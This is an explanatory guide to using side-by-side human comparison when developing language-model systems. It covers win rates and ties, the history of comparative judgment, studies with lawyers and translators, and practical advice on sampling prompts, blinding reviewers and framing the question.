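# Side-by-side human comparison of model outputs: how to use it during development and where it misleads

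## What side-by-side comparison is and why developers rely on it

Side-by-side comparison is a way to evaluate systems that generate text, images or code by showing a person two outputs for the same input and asking which is better, or whether they tie. Developers of language models use it mostly to judge changes. Suppose an online shop runs a chat assistant, and a customer writes, "My parcel never came. What do I do?" The current assistant replies with an apology and a list of seven things to try. The developer then adds a line to the assistant's standing instructions (its system prompt) asking for three sentences at most. With that line, the assistant tells the customer to ask the neighbours, wait until tomorrow evening, and then write back for a replacement. A colleague reads both replies without knowing which is which and picks the shorter one. If colleagues keep preferring the shorter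 replies over a few hundred customer messages, the developer keeps the new line; otherwise, the developer deletes it and tries something else.

A *variant* is a version of the system under development, defined by its prompt, training data or hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate in training or the amount of randomness in picking the next word). The *baseline* is the version that variants have to beat, usually the current one. A *reviewer* is anyone who judges outputs, whether the developer, a domain expert, a paid crowd worker or a user. *Blinding* means hiding from the reviewer which variant produced which output, which matters because the person who made a change usually hopes that it works.

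Suppose reviewers compare the two assistants on 200 messages. The variant wins 84 times, the baseline wins 66 times, and 50 comparisons end in a tie. The *win rate* is the share of decisive comparisons that the variant wins, which here is 84 out of 150, or 56%. Because the win rate excludes ties, it is reported alongside the tie rate, here 25% of all comparisons. A 56% win rate with no ties describes a very different change from the same win rate with 90% ties. The *preference margin*, written δ, is the win rate minus one half, or 0.06 in this case. It is zero if reviewers have no preference on balance and negative if they prefer the baseline.

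Other people count differently. With each tie as half a win, the same 200 judgments give 54.5%. With ties left in the denominator they give 42%, which looks like a defeat although the baseline won only 33%. A published win rate therefore means little until the reader knows what happened to the ties. (It also means little without the number of judgments. In 150 flips of a fair coin, heads comes up 84 times or more about one time in twelve.)

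### The development loop

Developers use side-by-side comparison in a loop. They change something, run the old and new versions on the same inputs, have reviewers compare the outputs, and keep or discard the change. A winning version becomes the baseline for the next comparison. At the smallest scale, one person does this with ten prompts and two browser windows.

Large companies run the same loop with more automation. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024) describes how it worked at Google, based on informal conversations with more than 20 engineers and researchers. A developer there picked a newly tuned model, a baseline (often the model then in use) and a few hundred to a few thousand prompts from academic benchmarks, other teams or users. A *model judge*, a language model that compares outputs in place of a person, first rated each pair several times, with the order of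 the two outputs swapped in half of the runs. Human evaluation came afterwards because it cost more.

The engineers wanted to know why a model had a win rate of 54%, and on which kinds of prompts it did well or badly, so many of them loaded the results into spreadsheets and read pairs of outputs, choosing rows at random or going straight to the highest and lowest scores. Much of the method's value comes from this reading, because it gives developers ideas for what to change next, whereas the win rate can tell them whether to keep the last change.

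Side-by-side comparison appeals to developers partly because they have to choose which of two versions to ship, and the comparison shows which one reviewers prefer. Reviewers can also start choosing before anyone has written down what a good answer is. But the result is only relative, so a variant that wins 70% of its comparisons against a bad baseline may still be bad.

Side-by-side comparison during development is easy to confuse with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also has people choose between pairs of outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, those choices become training data that the model learns from directly, whereas during development they go to a developer, who decides what to do about them.

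### The alternatives, and where fixed metrics fail

A developer who doesn't want to run comparisons has several other options:

- A fixed automatic metric computes a score by formula. BLEU, long the standard one in machine translation, counts the words and runs of words that an output shares with reference translations written by people.
- Reviewers can score outputs one at a time, say from 1 to 5, without seeing a rival.
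- A rubric splits quality into stated criteria ("gives the refund deadline", "invents no policy"), and the reviewer checks the output against each.
- A model judge can do the comparing, the scoring or the rubric-checking.
- A live A/B test sends a random part of the real users to the variant and the rest to the baseline, then measures what they do, for example whether they contact support again.

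The fixed metric is the cheapest of these and gives the same score every time. Few methods work better when a task has a checkable result, such as a number or a program that must pass its tests. It works less well for open-ended text because, as Kahng and colleagues point out, many different answers can be valid and collecting them is expensive.

In the shop example, a customer asks whether the shop will take back shoes worn outside, and the reference answer is "Sorry, we can only take back shoes that nobody has worn outdoors." One version of the assistant writes, "Unfortunately, footwear is not returnable after outside use," which is correct but shares no words with the reference. Another version writes, "Yes, we can take back shoes that somebody has worn outdoors." Nine of its eleven words appear in the reference, but it wrongly tells the customer that the shop will give a refund. A metric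 that counts shared words ranks the wrong answer far above the right one. More reference answers would help somewhat, but nobody can write down every good reply. Someone who knows the shop's policy can tell which answer is right in a few seconds.

### From psychology to public voting

The method is much older than language models. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave it a theory in 1927, which he called the "law of comparative judgment". He supposed that an item makes an impression each time a person considers it, and that the strength of this impression varies around an average. The closer two items' averages are, the more often this variation reverses their order, so that judges contradict each other and themselves. The share of judgments that favour A over B therefore shows how far apart A and B are. In the simplest version of the model, an even split means that the averages are equal,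 and an 84% preference means that they differ by one standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. The method requires no physical unit, so it works for qualities such as how extreme a statement about capital punishment is or how good a chatbot's reply is.

Thurstone's model treats disagreement as noise around one common scale, an assumption that still causes trouble. Developers can't tell from a 50% win rate alone whether reviewers are indifferent or whether half of them firmly prefer short replies and the other half firmly prefer long ones.

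In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model, which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s as a way to rate players in tournaments. Each item has a single positive strength, and its chance of beating another item is its share of their combined strength. The model made it possible to rank many items without comparing every pair.

Machine translation then made human comparison routine in language technology. Research groups entered their systems in a yearly contest, the shared task of the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, where every system translated the same texts. At first, judges scored translations for fluency and adequacy on five-point scales, but they agreed poorly with each other. From 2008 the organisers based the official results on rankings. A judge typically ranked five translations of one sentence, and the organisers converted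 each ranking into ten pairwise results. In 2017 they returned to scores for the main ranking of systems, this time on a 100-point scale.

Chatbots brought it back, with the public as reviewers. Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023 as a student research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types a prompt, reads the responses of two anonymous models and votes for one before learning which models they were. Arena's *FAQ* adds that votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, which the company computes with Bradley and Terry's model. The site also has a "Side by Side" mode, in which visitors choose the two models by name, and those votes don't count either. Despite their names, both modes are side-by-side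 comparisons in the ordinary sense, but only Battle Mode is blinded.

Arena is best known for its public leaderboard, but model developers also use it during development. They submit unreleased variants under codenames, collect votes from strangers, and use the results to help decide which variant to release. A variant's score goes on the public leaderboard under its official name only if the developer releases the variant and it meets Arena's policy.

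Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, says in *$100M in eight months* that by June 2026 the site had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, and had over 10 million visitors a month. No developer could assemble a reviewer pool of that size alone. But Arena's voters are self-selected and choose their own prompts, so a win there shows what its visitors prefer on the things they ask, and the shop's customers with missing parcels may want something else.

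*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that in October 2026, when investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, the company said it had expanded beyond human preference to measure factuality and agents' abilities as well. Angelopoulos described a newer service that measures whether AI agents complete long tasks and how often they make things up. Arena probably made this change because it is harder to compare the results of two agents that have each worked for hours on a codebase than to read two short replies side by side.

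### How people compare models today

Most comparison happens outside leaderboards, and there is little data on it. The best recent source is *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), a study of "vibe-testing", which means trying a model on one's own prompts and informally judging how well it does. Of the 51 people surveyed, 82% had done this. Another 14% weren't sure whether they had, which suggests how loose the practice is.

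When asked what they typically do, 73.5% of respondents said they try tasks from their own work, and 65.3% said they compare the outputs of different models. Only 39% rerun the same prompt to check whether the result is consistent. About half improvise their prompts each time, and one in ten has a consistent set. When judging an output, 92% look at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well it fits their workflow. Of those who answered, 86% had at some point found a model noticeably better or worse in use than they expected from its benchmark scores.

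The researchers recruited volunteers on X, Reddit and similar sites. About 47% called themselves experts in AI or machine learning, another 47% had a technical background such as engineering or data science, and 92% used AI tools every day. People who answer an unpaid survey about testing models are presumably keener on testing them than most, so the 82% figure is weak evidence about users in general and better evidence about people who build things with these models. But the questions were about trying out models, mostly ones that other people had made, and a developer who compares two versions of one system usually faces much smaller differences. None of the questions covered blinding, and someone who pastes a prompt into two chat windows knows which model wrote each answer.

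Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparison reports from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. Language models extracted the individual tests, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They concluded that people personalize both what they ask and what they value in the answer. For example, one tester asks for an explanation in terms of cooking and praises the reply for being familiar, while another wants code to paste straight into a project. The reports can show that such habits exist but not how common they are, because the researchers chose the reports for variety and searched for phrases like "feels" and "I prefer".

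In this work, the preferred model can change when both the prompt and the standard of judgment fit a particular user. On short Python problems, with a beginner student as the imagined user, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. It won 77% after a language model rewrote the problems in the beginner's voice, compared with 6% after a neutral rewording.

The beginner in those figures was one of four user profiles that the researchers wrote. When the programs' test results did not decide the winner, model judges, not human reviewers, chose on the beginner's behalf. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons, only eight of which used personalised prompts. They mostly agreed with the model judges on the original wording, but the check was inconclusive on the personalised prompts. The rewriting also changed length, context, constraints and requested style at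 once, so it isn't clear which of these changes affected the judges' choices. It also isn't known whether real beginners would change their preferences in the same way. A developer can find out for a particular product by having its users compare the same two variants twice, once on tidy test prompts and once on prompts in their own words.

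## Deciding between comparison, scoring and automatic measures

Side-by-side comparison works best when a developer has to choose between two versions, nobody can write down in advance what makes an output good, and a reviewer can see the difference by reading. If one of these conditions fails, another method is usually better. For example, a shop that wants to know whether its assistant is good enough for customers learns little from finding that reviewers prefer it to last month's version.

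It is harder to decide whether reviewers should compare two outputs or score each one alone, because both methods work for open-ended text and take up the same people's time.

### A test with lawyers

The most direct evidence comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged documents that a language model had written for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase or finding the weak points in a motion.

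Any such test requires knowing which document is better without relying on either method, so the researchers created the differences in quality themselves. They told Claude Opus 4.6 to write at one of three levels ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") on six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness, and generated 50 documents per level for each task. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three against a rubric that legal experts had written for the task, or picked the better document in each of the three possible pairs. Lawyers switched method from one task to the next. Together they produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

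When lawyers compared two documents, they picked the one with the higher intended level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores put a pair in the intended order 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half right. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, and the median rubric score took 4.73 minutes. A developer would save more time than this difference suggests, because judging two variants on one prompt takes either one comparison (about 2 minutes) or two rubric scores (about 9.5 minutes).

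The researchers also pooled all the judgments on each task into a single ranking of the three levels and compared it with the intended ranking using a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for a complete reversal and about 0 on average for a random order. The correlation averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics.

Pooling makes a difference of only 13 percentage points between individual judgments look like the difference between success and failure. Each pair of levels within a task received about 17 choices. If 17 people each have a 66.9% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each has a 54.2% chance, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. The real figures were close to this. For neighbouring levels, pooled comparisons gave the intended order in 88% of cases and pooled rubric scores in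 57%. The 0.908 therefore describes a large panel. A developer who asks three colleagues, each with a 66.9% chance of being right, can expect their majority to be right about 74% of the time.

Collecting more scores might not have made the rubrics more accurate. Averaging removes the lawyers' random errors, but if the criteria don't cover what separates the levels, the averaged scores still rank the documents in the wrong order. Documents from two different levels got the same points on any single criterion about three quarters of the time. A finer rubric might have done better, so the result is stronger evidence against these rubrics than against rubrics in general.

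### What happened when the weaker document was longer

Length is a bigger problem for the result. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the document of higher intended quality was also longer, and the excellent version was typically twice as long as the intermediate one. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers rejudge pairs they had already seen, with the weaker document replaced. Claude wrote each replacement at the same lower quality setting, but it was longer than the excellent document by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. Across 300 judgments, the excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

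To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. With *L* for the part that goes with length and *Q* for everything else:

- before the swap: 0.703 = 0.5 + *Q* + *L*
- after the swap: 0.437 = 0.5 + *Q* − *L*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *L* = 0.133, and adding them gives *Q* = 0.070. About 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage is associated with length. The excellent document would win about 57% of the time against a rival of equal length. This estimate is rough because the 95% interval for *Q* is 0.7 to 13.2 points.

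This weakens the main result considerably. A 57% win rate is not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs. Nobody rescored the lengthened documents with the rubrics, so it is unknown whether comparison would still beat scoring if length were equal.

But the 66% isn't all bias. A longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one leaves out, and asking Claude for more words may have made the "weaker" document better. The lawyers didn't simply pick the longer text either, because that would have given them 99.3% and not 66.9%. It seems fair to conclude that comparison is fast and picks up differences well, including differences in length that the developer may not care about. (Length and formatting come up again under what sways reviewers.)

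Some of the speed may come from skimming, since two minutes is little time to read two legal documents. Lawyers' choices matched the intended order 70.8% of the time when they took longer than the median and 64.9% when they were quicker. Lawyers with 20 or more years of experience matched it only 55.7% of the time, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by length, or their idea of an excellent document may differ from the one in the prompt, but the data can't separate these explanations.

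### Seeing one output or two

Comparison and scoring can disagree even when every reviewer is careful. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, but among students who saw only one, those shown the one that looked new tended to offer more.

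Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with 20,000, but people can tell that a torn cover is bad without a comparison. The easy feature therefore determines the judgment when a person sees only one option (*separate evaluation*), while the hard feature counts for more when a person sees both (*joint evaluation*).

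In another of Hsee's experiments, students set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered the more experienced one $26,800 and the other $32,700.

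The same can happen with the shop's assistant. A customer asks, "Can I return a lamp I bought in the sale?" Reply A is "Of course! Just bring it back with your receipt and we'll sort it out." Reply B is "Sale items: return within 14 days, unused, with receipt. Store credit only." Both are true as far as they go. Suppose reviewers rate tone and completeness from 1 to 5, and the average of the two is the overall score:

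| | Tone | Completeness, seen alone | Overall, seen alone | Completeness, side by side | Overall, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 5 | 3 | 4.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Reply B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

A reviewer who sees only one reply and doesn't know the returns policy can't tell what is missing, so both replies get a 3 for completeness and Reply A wins on tone. When the replies are side by side, the reviewer notices that Reply A leaves out the deadline and the store credit, and Reply B wins. The numbers are invented, but both columns of overall scores are for the same two replies.

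Scoring each reply on its own would be a mistake in this example, even though customers normally see only one, because the customer who liked Reply A will be angry on day 15. Hsee (1998) found a similar problem with dinnerware. People who saw only one set judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, which is plainly the better choice.

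Hsee and colleagues imagine the opposite case, in which a buyer chooses between two loudspeakers, one of which is ugly but sounds slightly better. In the shop, the buyer hears the difference and takes the ugly one. At home, without the other speaker to compare, the buyer no longer notices the better sound but still sees the ugliness. A reviewer may likewise pick a reply for a slightly more elegant phrase that no customer would miss. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments don't settle whether either way of evaluating is reliable. A developer can at least ask whether the difference that decided a comparison would matter to someone who never saw the other output.

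Reviewers can also judge a hard-to-assess feature without a comparison if they know its range. Hsee showed this with two CD players, one with less sound distortion and the other with room for more discs. Students who saw only one player offered more if it was the one that held more discs, while students who saw both leaned towards the one with less distortion. When Hsee told another group the best and worst distortion figures on the market, they offered more for the player with less distortion whether they saw one player or both. For the shop, this would mean giving reviewers the returns policy before they score anything.

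### What machine translation settled on

Machine translation researchers have tried more ways of collecting human judgments than almost anyone else. WMT, the field's yearly contest, stopped using rankings in 2017. Rankings don't measure how good a translation is, and a system looks worse than it is if reviewers happen to see it only next to strong rivals, unless a statistical model corrects for this. Showing every system's output at once is also hard when the texts are whole documents.

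In later methods, reviewers mark errors rather than only giving a score. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts record the type and severity of each error in a translation, and a formula converts these into a score. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), reviewers mark errors as minor or major without recording their type, then give a score from 0 to 100 themselves. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes both as de facto gold standards at WMT.

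Both normally show one translation at a time. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reviewers do better when they see several together. Professional translators judged English-to-Japanese translations from nine systems and one human. They saw one to four translations of the same document at a time, marked the errors in each and gave it a score. Disagreement in this table is the average gap, in points out of 100, between two scores for the same translation. The last column is the mean of the scores for the nine systems and the human.

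| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Disagreement between reviewers | Disagreement with oneself | Errors marked per segment | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 | 79.7 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 76.9 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 76.8 |

The researchers recommend showing three translations side by side, which cut the time per segment by 31% and gave the best agreement between reviewers. The gain in quality is less clear than the time saving. Reviewers were no more self-consistent with three translations than with one, and they marked fewer errors. They may have stopped marking harmless oddities once they saw that every translation had them, or they may have read less closely. We can't tell which without a list of the true errors. Two translations, the layout of an ordinary side-by-side comparison,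 saved nearly as much time but produced the least self-consistent scores.

Reviewers also gave scores nearly seven points higher on average with two translations on screen than with one, even though the 0–100 scale and its written descriptions stayed the same. The human translation rose from fifth place with one translation on screen to third place with three. This could be an effect of joint evaluation, but it may also be chance, since only a handful of translators took part. The quality of the other translations on screen mattered less, as a translation scored only about half a point lower on average when a stronger one appeared beside it.

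Better instructions helped too. In a separate, smaller trial with one translation on screen, Zouhar and colleagues replaced the standard ESA instructions with a tutorial, clearer guidelines and a description of what each band of scores means. Disagreement between reviewers fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points and the number of errors they marked per segment rose from 2.8 to 3.5, but each segment took 16 seconds longer.

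WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation as one of the largest changes to its 2026 contest, and said it would no longer use automatic scores to drop weak systems before human evaluation. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the released data contain 102,060 judged items and 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems. So translation researchers have gone back to showing outputs together, but they still ask for a score and the errors, not just a winner. A developer can do something similar by asking reviewers to mark the worst error in each output after they choose. Errors are harder to mark in chat replies, though, because reviewers often have nothing like a translation's source text to check each sentence against.

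### What a choice between two outputs leaves out

A win rate only shows how outputs compare with each other, so a reply with a made-up refund deadline can win if the other reply has one too. To catch this, the developer can give reviewers a "neither is acceptable" option, or have them score a sample of the winning outputs one at a time against a fixed standard.

A win rate is also poor evidence of why one version won. When the shop's three-sentence replies win 56% of decisive comparisons, customers may like short replies in general, or the old replies may have contained one annoying suggestion that the new limit happened to cut. Rubric scores and marked errors help because they can be broken down by criterion. Yang and colleagues make this case for rubrics despite their own result, and suggest giving reviewers a rubric as an aid while they compare.

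Win rates between successive versions also can't be reliably combined to measure progress over several months. Suppose May's version beats April's in 60% of comparisons, and June's beats May's in 60%. In the Bradley-Terry model, each new version has 1.5 times the strength of the previous one, so June's has 2.25 times the strength of April's and should beat it 69% of the time (2.25 out of 3.25). But this prediction depends on reviewers judging all three versions on one scale. If May's change made replies shorter and June's made them warmer but vaguer, reviewers could prefer each version to the one before and still prefer April's to June's. It is safer to keep April's version running and compare June's with it directly.

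Scores collected at different times are easier to compare than side-by-side judgments, but only if the instructions, the screen layout and preferably the reviewers stay the same. The seven-point shift in the translation scores occurred with the same translations and the same scale, and was probably caused by the layout.

### When a metric or a model judge is better

A program can check whether the shop's assistant quotes the right refund amount, links to a page that exists and answers within two seconds. Reviewers are slower at these checks and can miss a wrong digit in a pleasant reply.

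Model judges are useful when there are more outputs than people can read, and they can cost much less than human evaluation. *Beyond Prompts* describes a model-based evaluator that finds translation errors about as well as human experts do, for roughly a twentieth of the cost. Model judges can also come close to human judgments in side-by-side comparisons. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) had GPT-5-mini pick the more helpful of two replies and checked its choices against those of native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese, on about 100 pairs per language. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.63 and 0.66. When neither the model nor the person called a tie, they picked the same winner 88% to 93% of the time.

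That is encouraging, although the check used only one person per language. Most disagreements were about whether a pair was a tie, which matters because two versions of one system often produce nearly equal outputs. A developer can easily run the same check by having colleagues judge 100 pairs from the product before trusting a model judge with thousands.

Document length can inflate a model judge's score, just as it can a person's. On the legal documents, Claude Opus 4.8 picked the higher intended level in 89.0% of pairs, compared with 66.9% for the lawyers. But a program that always picked the longer document would have reached 99.3%, and the researchers ran the length reversal only with lawyers. The model's higher score may therefore reflect better judgment of legal writing or just a stronger bias toward long documents.

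Automatic measures may also favour a system that the developer has already improved using a metric or model judge. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), the WMT organisers published early results from automatic metrics and warned that these might favour systems that generate several translations and use an automatic quality measure to choose among them. They based the official ranking on human evaluation. A shop that tunes its prompt to raise a model judge's scores has the same problem and should have people make the final comparison.

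| What the developer needs | Method to use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| To verify a fact, format or test result | Automatic check | It covers only what somebody thought to check |
| To choose between two versions of open-ended text | Side-by-side comparison by people | Reviewers may reward length |
| To screen more outputs than people can read | Model judge, after a check on about 100 human choices | Near-ties, and tuning to the judge |
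| To know whether outputs are good enough | Scores with a description of each level | Reviewers may not see what is missing |
| To find out what to fix | Rubric or marked errors | Slow, and the criteria may miss the point |
| To track progress over months | Direct comparison with a saved old version, plus fixed checks | Reviewers and prompts may change |
| To learn what customers do | Live A/B test | Real customers receive the worse version |

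## Preparing the comparison: prompts, outputs, blinding and the question asked

Over two years, the shop's system prompt has grown to 1,200 words because someone added a line after every complaint. One line bans exclamation marks, another explains gift cards, and two contradict each other about refunds. A colleague cuts the prompt to 300 words, and the team wants to know whether this variant produces better replies than the 1,200-word baseline.

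Before generating any replies, the team should write down what it will do with each possible result, because rules made after seeing the results will probably favour the team's own idea. A shorter prompt costs less to run, so the team may want to keep it even if reviewers have no preference on balance. The team may also want to drop the shorter prompt if replies to complaints get worse, whatever the win rate.

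Only the system prompt should differ between the two versions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which one model answered each user's question twice, with and without notes about the user, and the user chose between the answers. When Claude Opus 5 wrote both answers, users preferred the answer written with notes by 48.1% to 36.5%, and the rest were ties. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both, they preferred the answer written without notes by 59.5% to 30.7%. If the shop switches models in the same week that it shortens the prompt, a win could come from either change or from the combination.

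Cutting 900 words makes many changes at once. The team can still use the comparison to decide whether to keep the short prompt, but not to identify which deleted lines made the difference. To find that out, they would have to restore lines in groups and compare again.

### Drawing customer messages

The team should draw the prompts at random from customer messages in the chat log rather than write them from memory. People remember unusual messages and tidy up the wording, and this team best remembers the complaints that led to lines in the old prompt. Real messages contain typos or two questions at once, and some are just "still nothing!!". The team should include any earlier turns the assistant would have seen, and remove names and addresses before reviewers read the messages.

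A purely random draw can contain too few messages from a rare category. Suppose 60% of messages are about deliveries, 25% about returns and 10% about products, and 5% are complaints. A draw of 200 would contain only about ten complaints. The team therefore draws 50 from each category and weights the results by each category's share of messages. If the short prompt wins 60% of the delivery comparisons, 50% of those on returns and on products, and 30% of those on complaints, with no ties, its plain average is 47.5% and its weighted average is 55%. The weighted average estimates how often the short prompt would win across the messages customers send, but the team should still look into its low win rate on complaints.

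Very easy messages waste reviewers' time. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena in which roughly 30–40% of comparisons ended in a tie. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts, and ties were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. When a customer asks for the opening hours, both versions of the assistant will probably give the same answer. The team can sample fewer of these messages if it treats them as a separate category and gives that category its proper weight in the overall result.

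The team draws 400 messages, 100 per category, and splits each category in half at random. One half becomes the development prompts, which the team reuses while improving the assistant. The team keeps the other half unused until the confirmation round, because reuse inflates scores on the development prompts. All messages from one customer go into the same half, since someone who asked about a parcel on Monday probably asked almost the same thing on Tuesday.

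The team should make this split before it sees any replies. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) likewise fixed the 160 writing tasks in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* before any model wrote a story, so they could not use the stories to pick tasks that suited their hypothesis.

The sample is worth comparing with the rest of the log. If the sampled messages are noticeably longer or politer, something went wrong with the draw. For example, the export may have left out every conversation that a human employee had to take over.

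### Generating the replies

Both versions should answer every message under the same settings, including the model version, the amount of randomness, the length limit and the help pages the assistant can look up. They should also answer on the same day, because an update to the model or the help pages between runs could be mistaken for an effect of the prompt.

The team then has to use the replies as they come out, without selecting the better ones. Suppose the two prompts were equally good, but a developer generated two replies with the new prompt, kept the better one and compared it with a single reply from the old prompt. Each of the three replies is equally likely to be the best, and two of them come from the new prompt, so the new prompt would win 67% of comparisons.

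Throwing away broken replies can bias the result too. If the short prompt causes more replies to cut off mid-sentence, customers will see those replies, so reviewers should see them as well.

Selecting which pairs reviewers see changes what the result means. For each participant in the memory study, a language model screened 100 pairs of answers and picked the 15 in which the notes about the user made the most difference. This saves reviewers from reading near-identical answers, but their preferences describe only the questions on which the notes mattered. The shop could skip pairs of identical replies, as long as it counts each pair as a tie.

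Most assistants give a different reply each time they answer the same message. If a version invents a policy in one reply out of ten, there is a 90% chance that a single reply won't show the problem, and a 59% chance that none of five replies will. Where replies vary a lot, the team should generate several per message and pair them at random. But if reviewers only have time for 200 judgments, the team will usually learn more from 200 different messages than from 40 messages with five pairs each, because replies to the same message tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses.

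### Hiding which reply is which

Reviewers should see two replies with neutral labels, and a program should randomise their order for each pair. Liip, a company that builds chatbots for organisations, compares old and new system prompts this way. It also shuffles the order separately for each reviewer, so the reply labelled "A" for one person may be labelled "B" for another.

Position can affect people's choices without their noticing. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

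Random order stops reviewers' habit of picking the left reply from favouring one version, though it doesn't remove the habit. Suppose reviewers truly prefer the new replies 60% of the time, but pick the left reply without thinking in one pair out of five. If the new reply is always on the left, it wins 68% of comparisons. In random order it wins 58%, slightly below the true 60%. The team can check for the habit by counting how often the left reply wins. In random order, this should be about half the time if reviewers don't favour the left, whichever version is better.

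Reviewers should also see the replies as customers will see them. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) asked reviewers to ignore the raw Markdown in their spreadsheet, such as asterisks for bold text. That is hard to do, and the raw Markdown probably hurts whichever version uses more formatting. hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends making emails look like emails. For the shop, that means showing both replies in its chat window, with the same font and width.

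Hiding the labels achieves little if reviewers can recognise the source from the text. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers of nine languages, all with expertise in language technology, to tell human writing from machine writing. The participants were right 87.6% of the time on average. Bullet points and Markdown symbols were among the signs that helped reveal which text was machine-written.

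Ten reviewers also chose which texts they preferred. They generally preferred human writing for Chinese essays and answers to questions, where they recognised it almost every time. They preferred machine text in at least two thirds of cases for Russian and Arabic summaries and Arabic tweets, where they recognised human writing less often.

Wang and colleagues suspect that people favour human writing once they recognise it. That may be right, but the kind of text varied along with how easy it was to recognise, and people may simply write better essays than summaries. Recognition also didn't decide every preference, since three of four reviewers preferred the machine's answers to emotional questions from the same Chinese site.

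Wang and colleagues also found that people recognised machine text more easily beside a human text than on its own, though the kinds of text differed here too. If the layout explains the difference, showing outputs side by side makes blinding harder. The shop compares two machine-written replies, which are probably harder to tell apart, but after thirty pairs a reviewer may notice that one version never uses exclamation marks.

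The shop's team can test its blinding by asking reviewers to guess which reply came from the new prompt. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes a study that asked reviewers which answer in each pair looked more like a real user's and, separately, which one they would like or endorse. Reviewers may assume that the better reply is the new one. If the new prompt wins 60% of comparisons, they would then guess right 60% of the time without recognising anything. Guesses that are much more accurate than that suggest the blinding has failed.

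### What reviewers can answer

The question put to reviewers should match the decision the comparison will inform. Reviewers asked "Which reply is better?" have to decide for themselves what "better" means. Asking "Which reply would help this customer more?" at least makes clear whose needs count.

In a *forced choice*, reviewers must pick one of the two outputs. Every pair then yields a preference, but some of those preferences are nearly random.

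Even with a tie option, people often report a preference between samples that are meant to be identical. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave more than 2,000 people paired preference tests with two supposedly identical samples. With potato chips and a single "no preference" option, only about 30% chose it. When there were two or three versions of "no preference", the share rose to as much as 60%. Taste testers presumably expect a difference, and reviewers of chatbot replies may do the same. Because the tie rate depends partly on which tie options are offered, the shop should keep the same ones from round to round.

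Researchers also disagree about what ties mean. Tang and colleagues found that ties were hardly more common between models with similar ratings, and concluded that ties mostly reflect the prompt. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a strong negative correlation (−0.575) between a pair's tie rate and how clearly people preferred one of the two models. The results may differ partly because that paper measured the preference within each pair, whereas Tang and colleagues used ratings based on many opponents. The shop can look at ties by category. If they are concentrated in questions about opening hours, the messages are too easy. If they are common everywhere, the two prompts probably produce similar replies.

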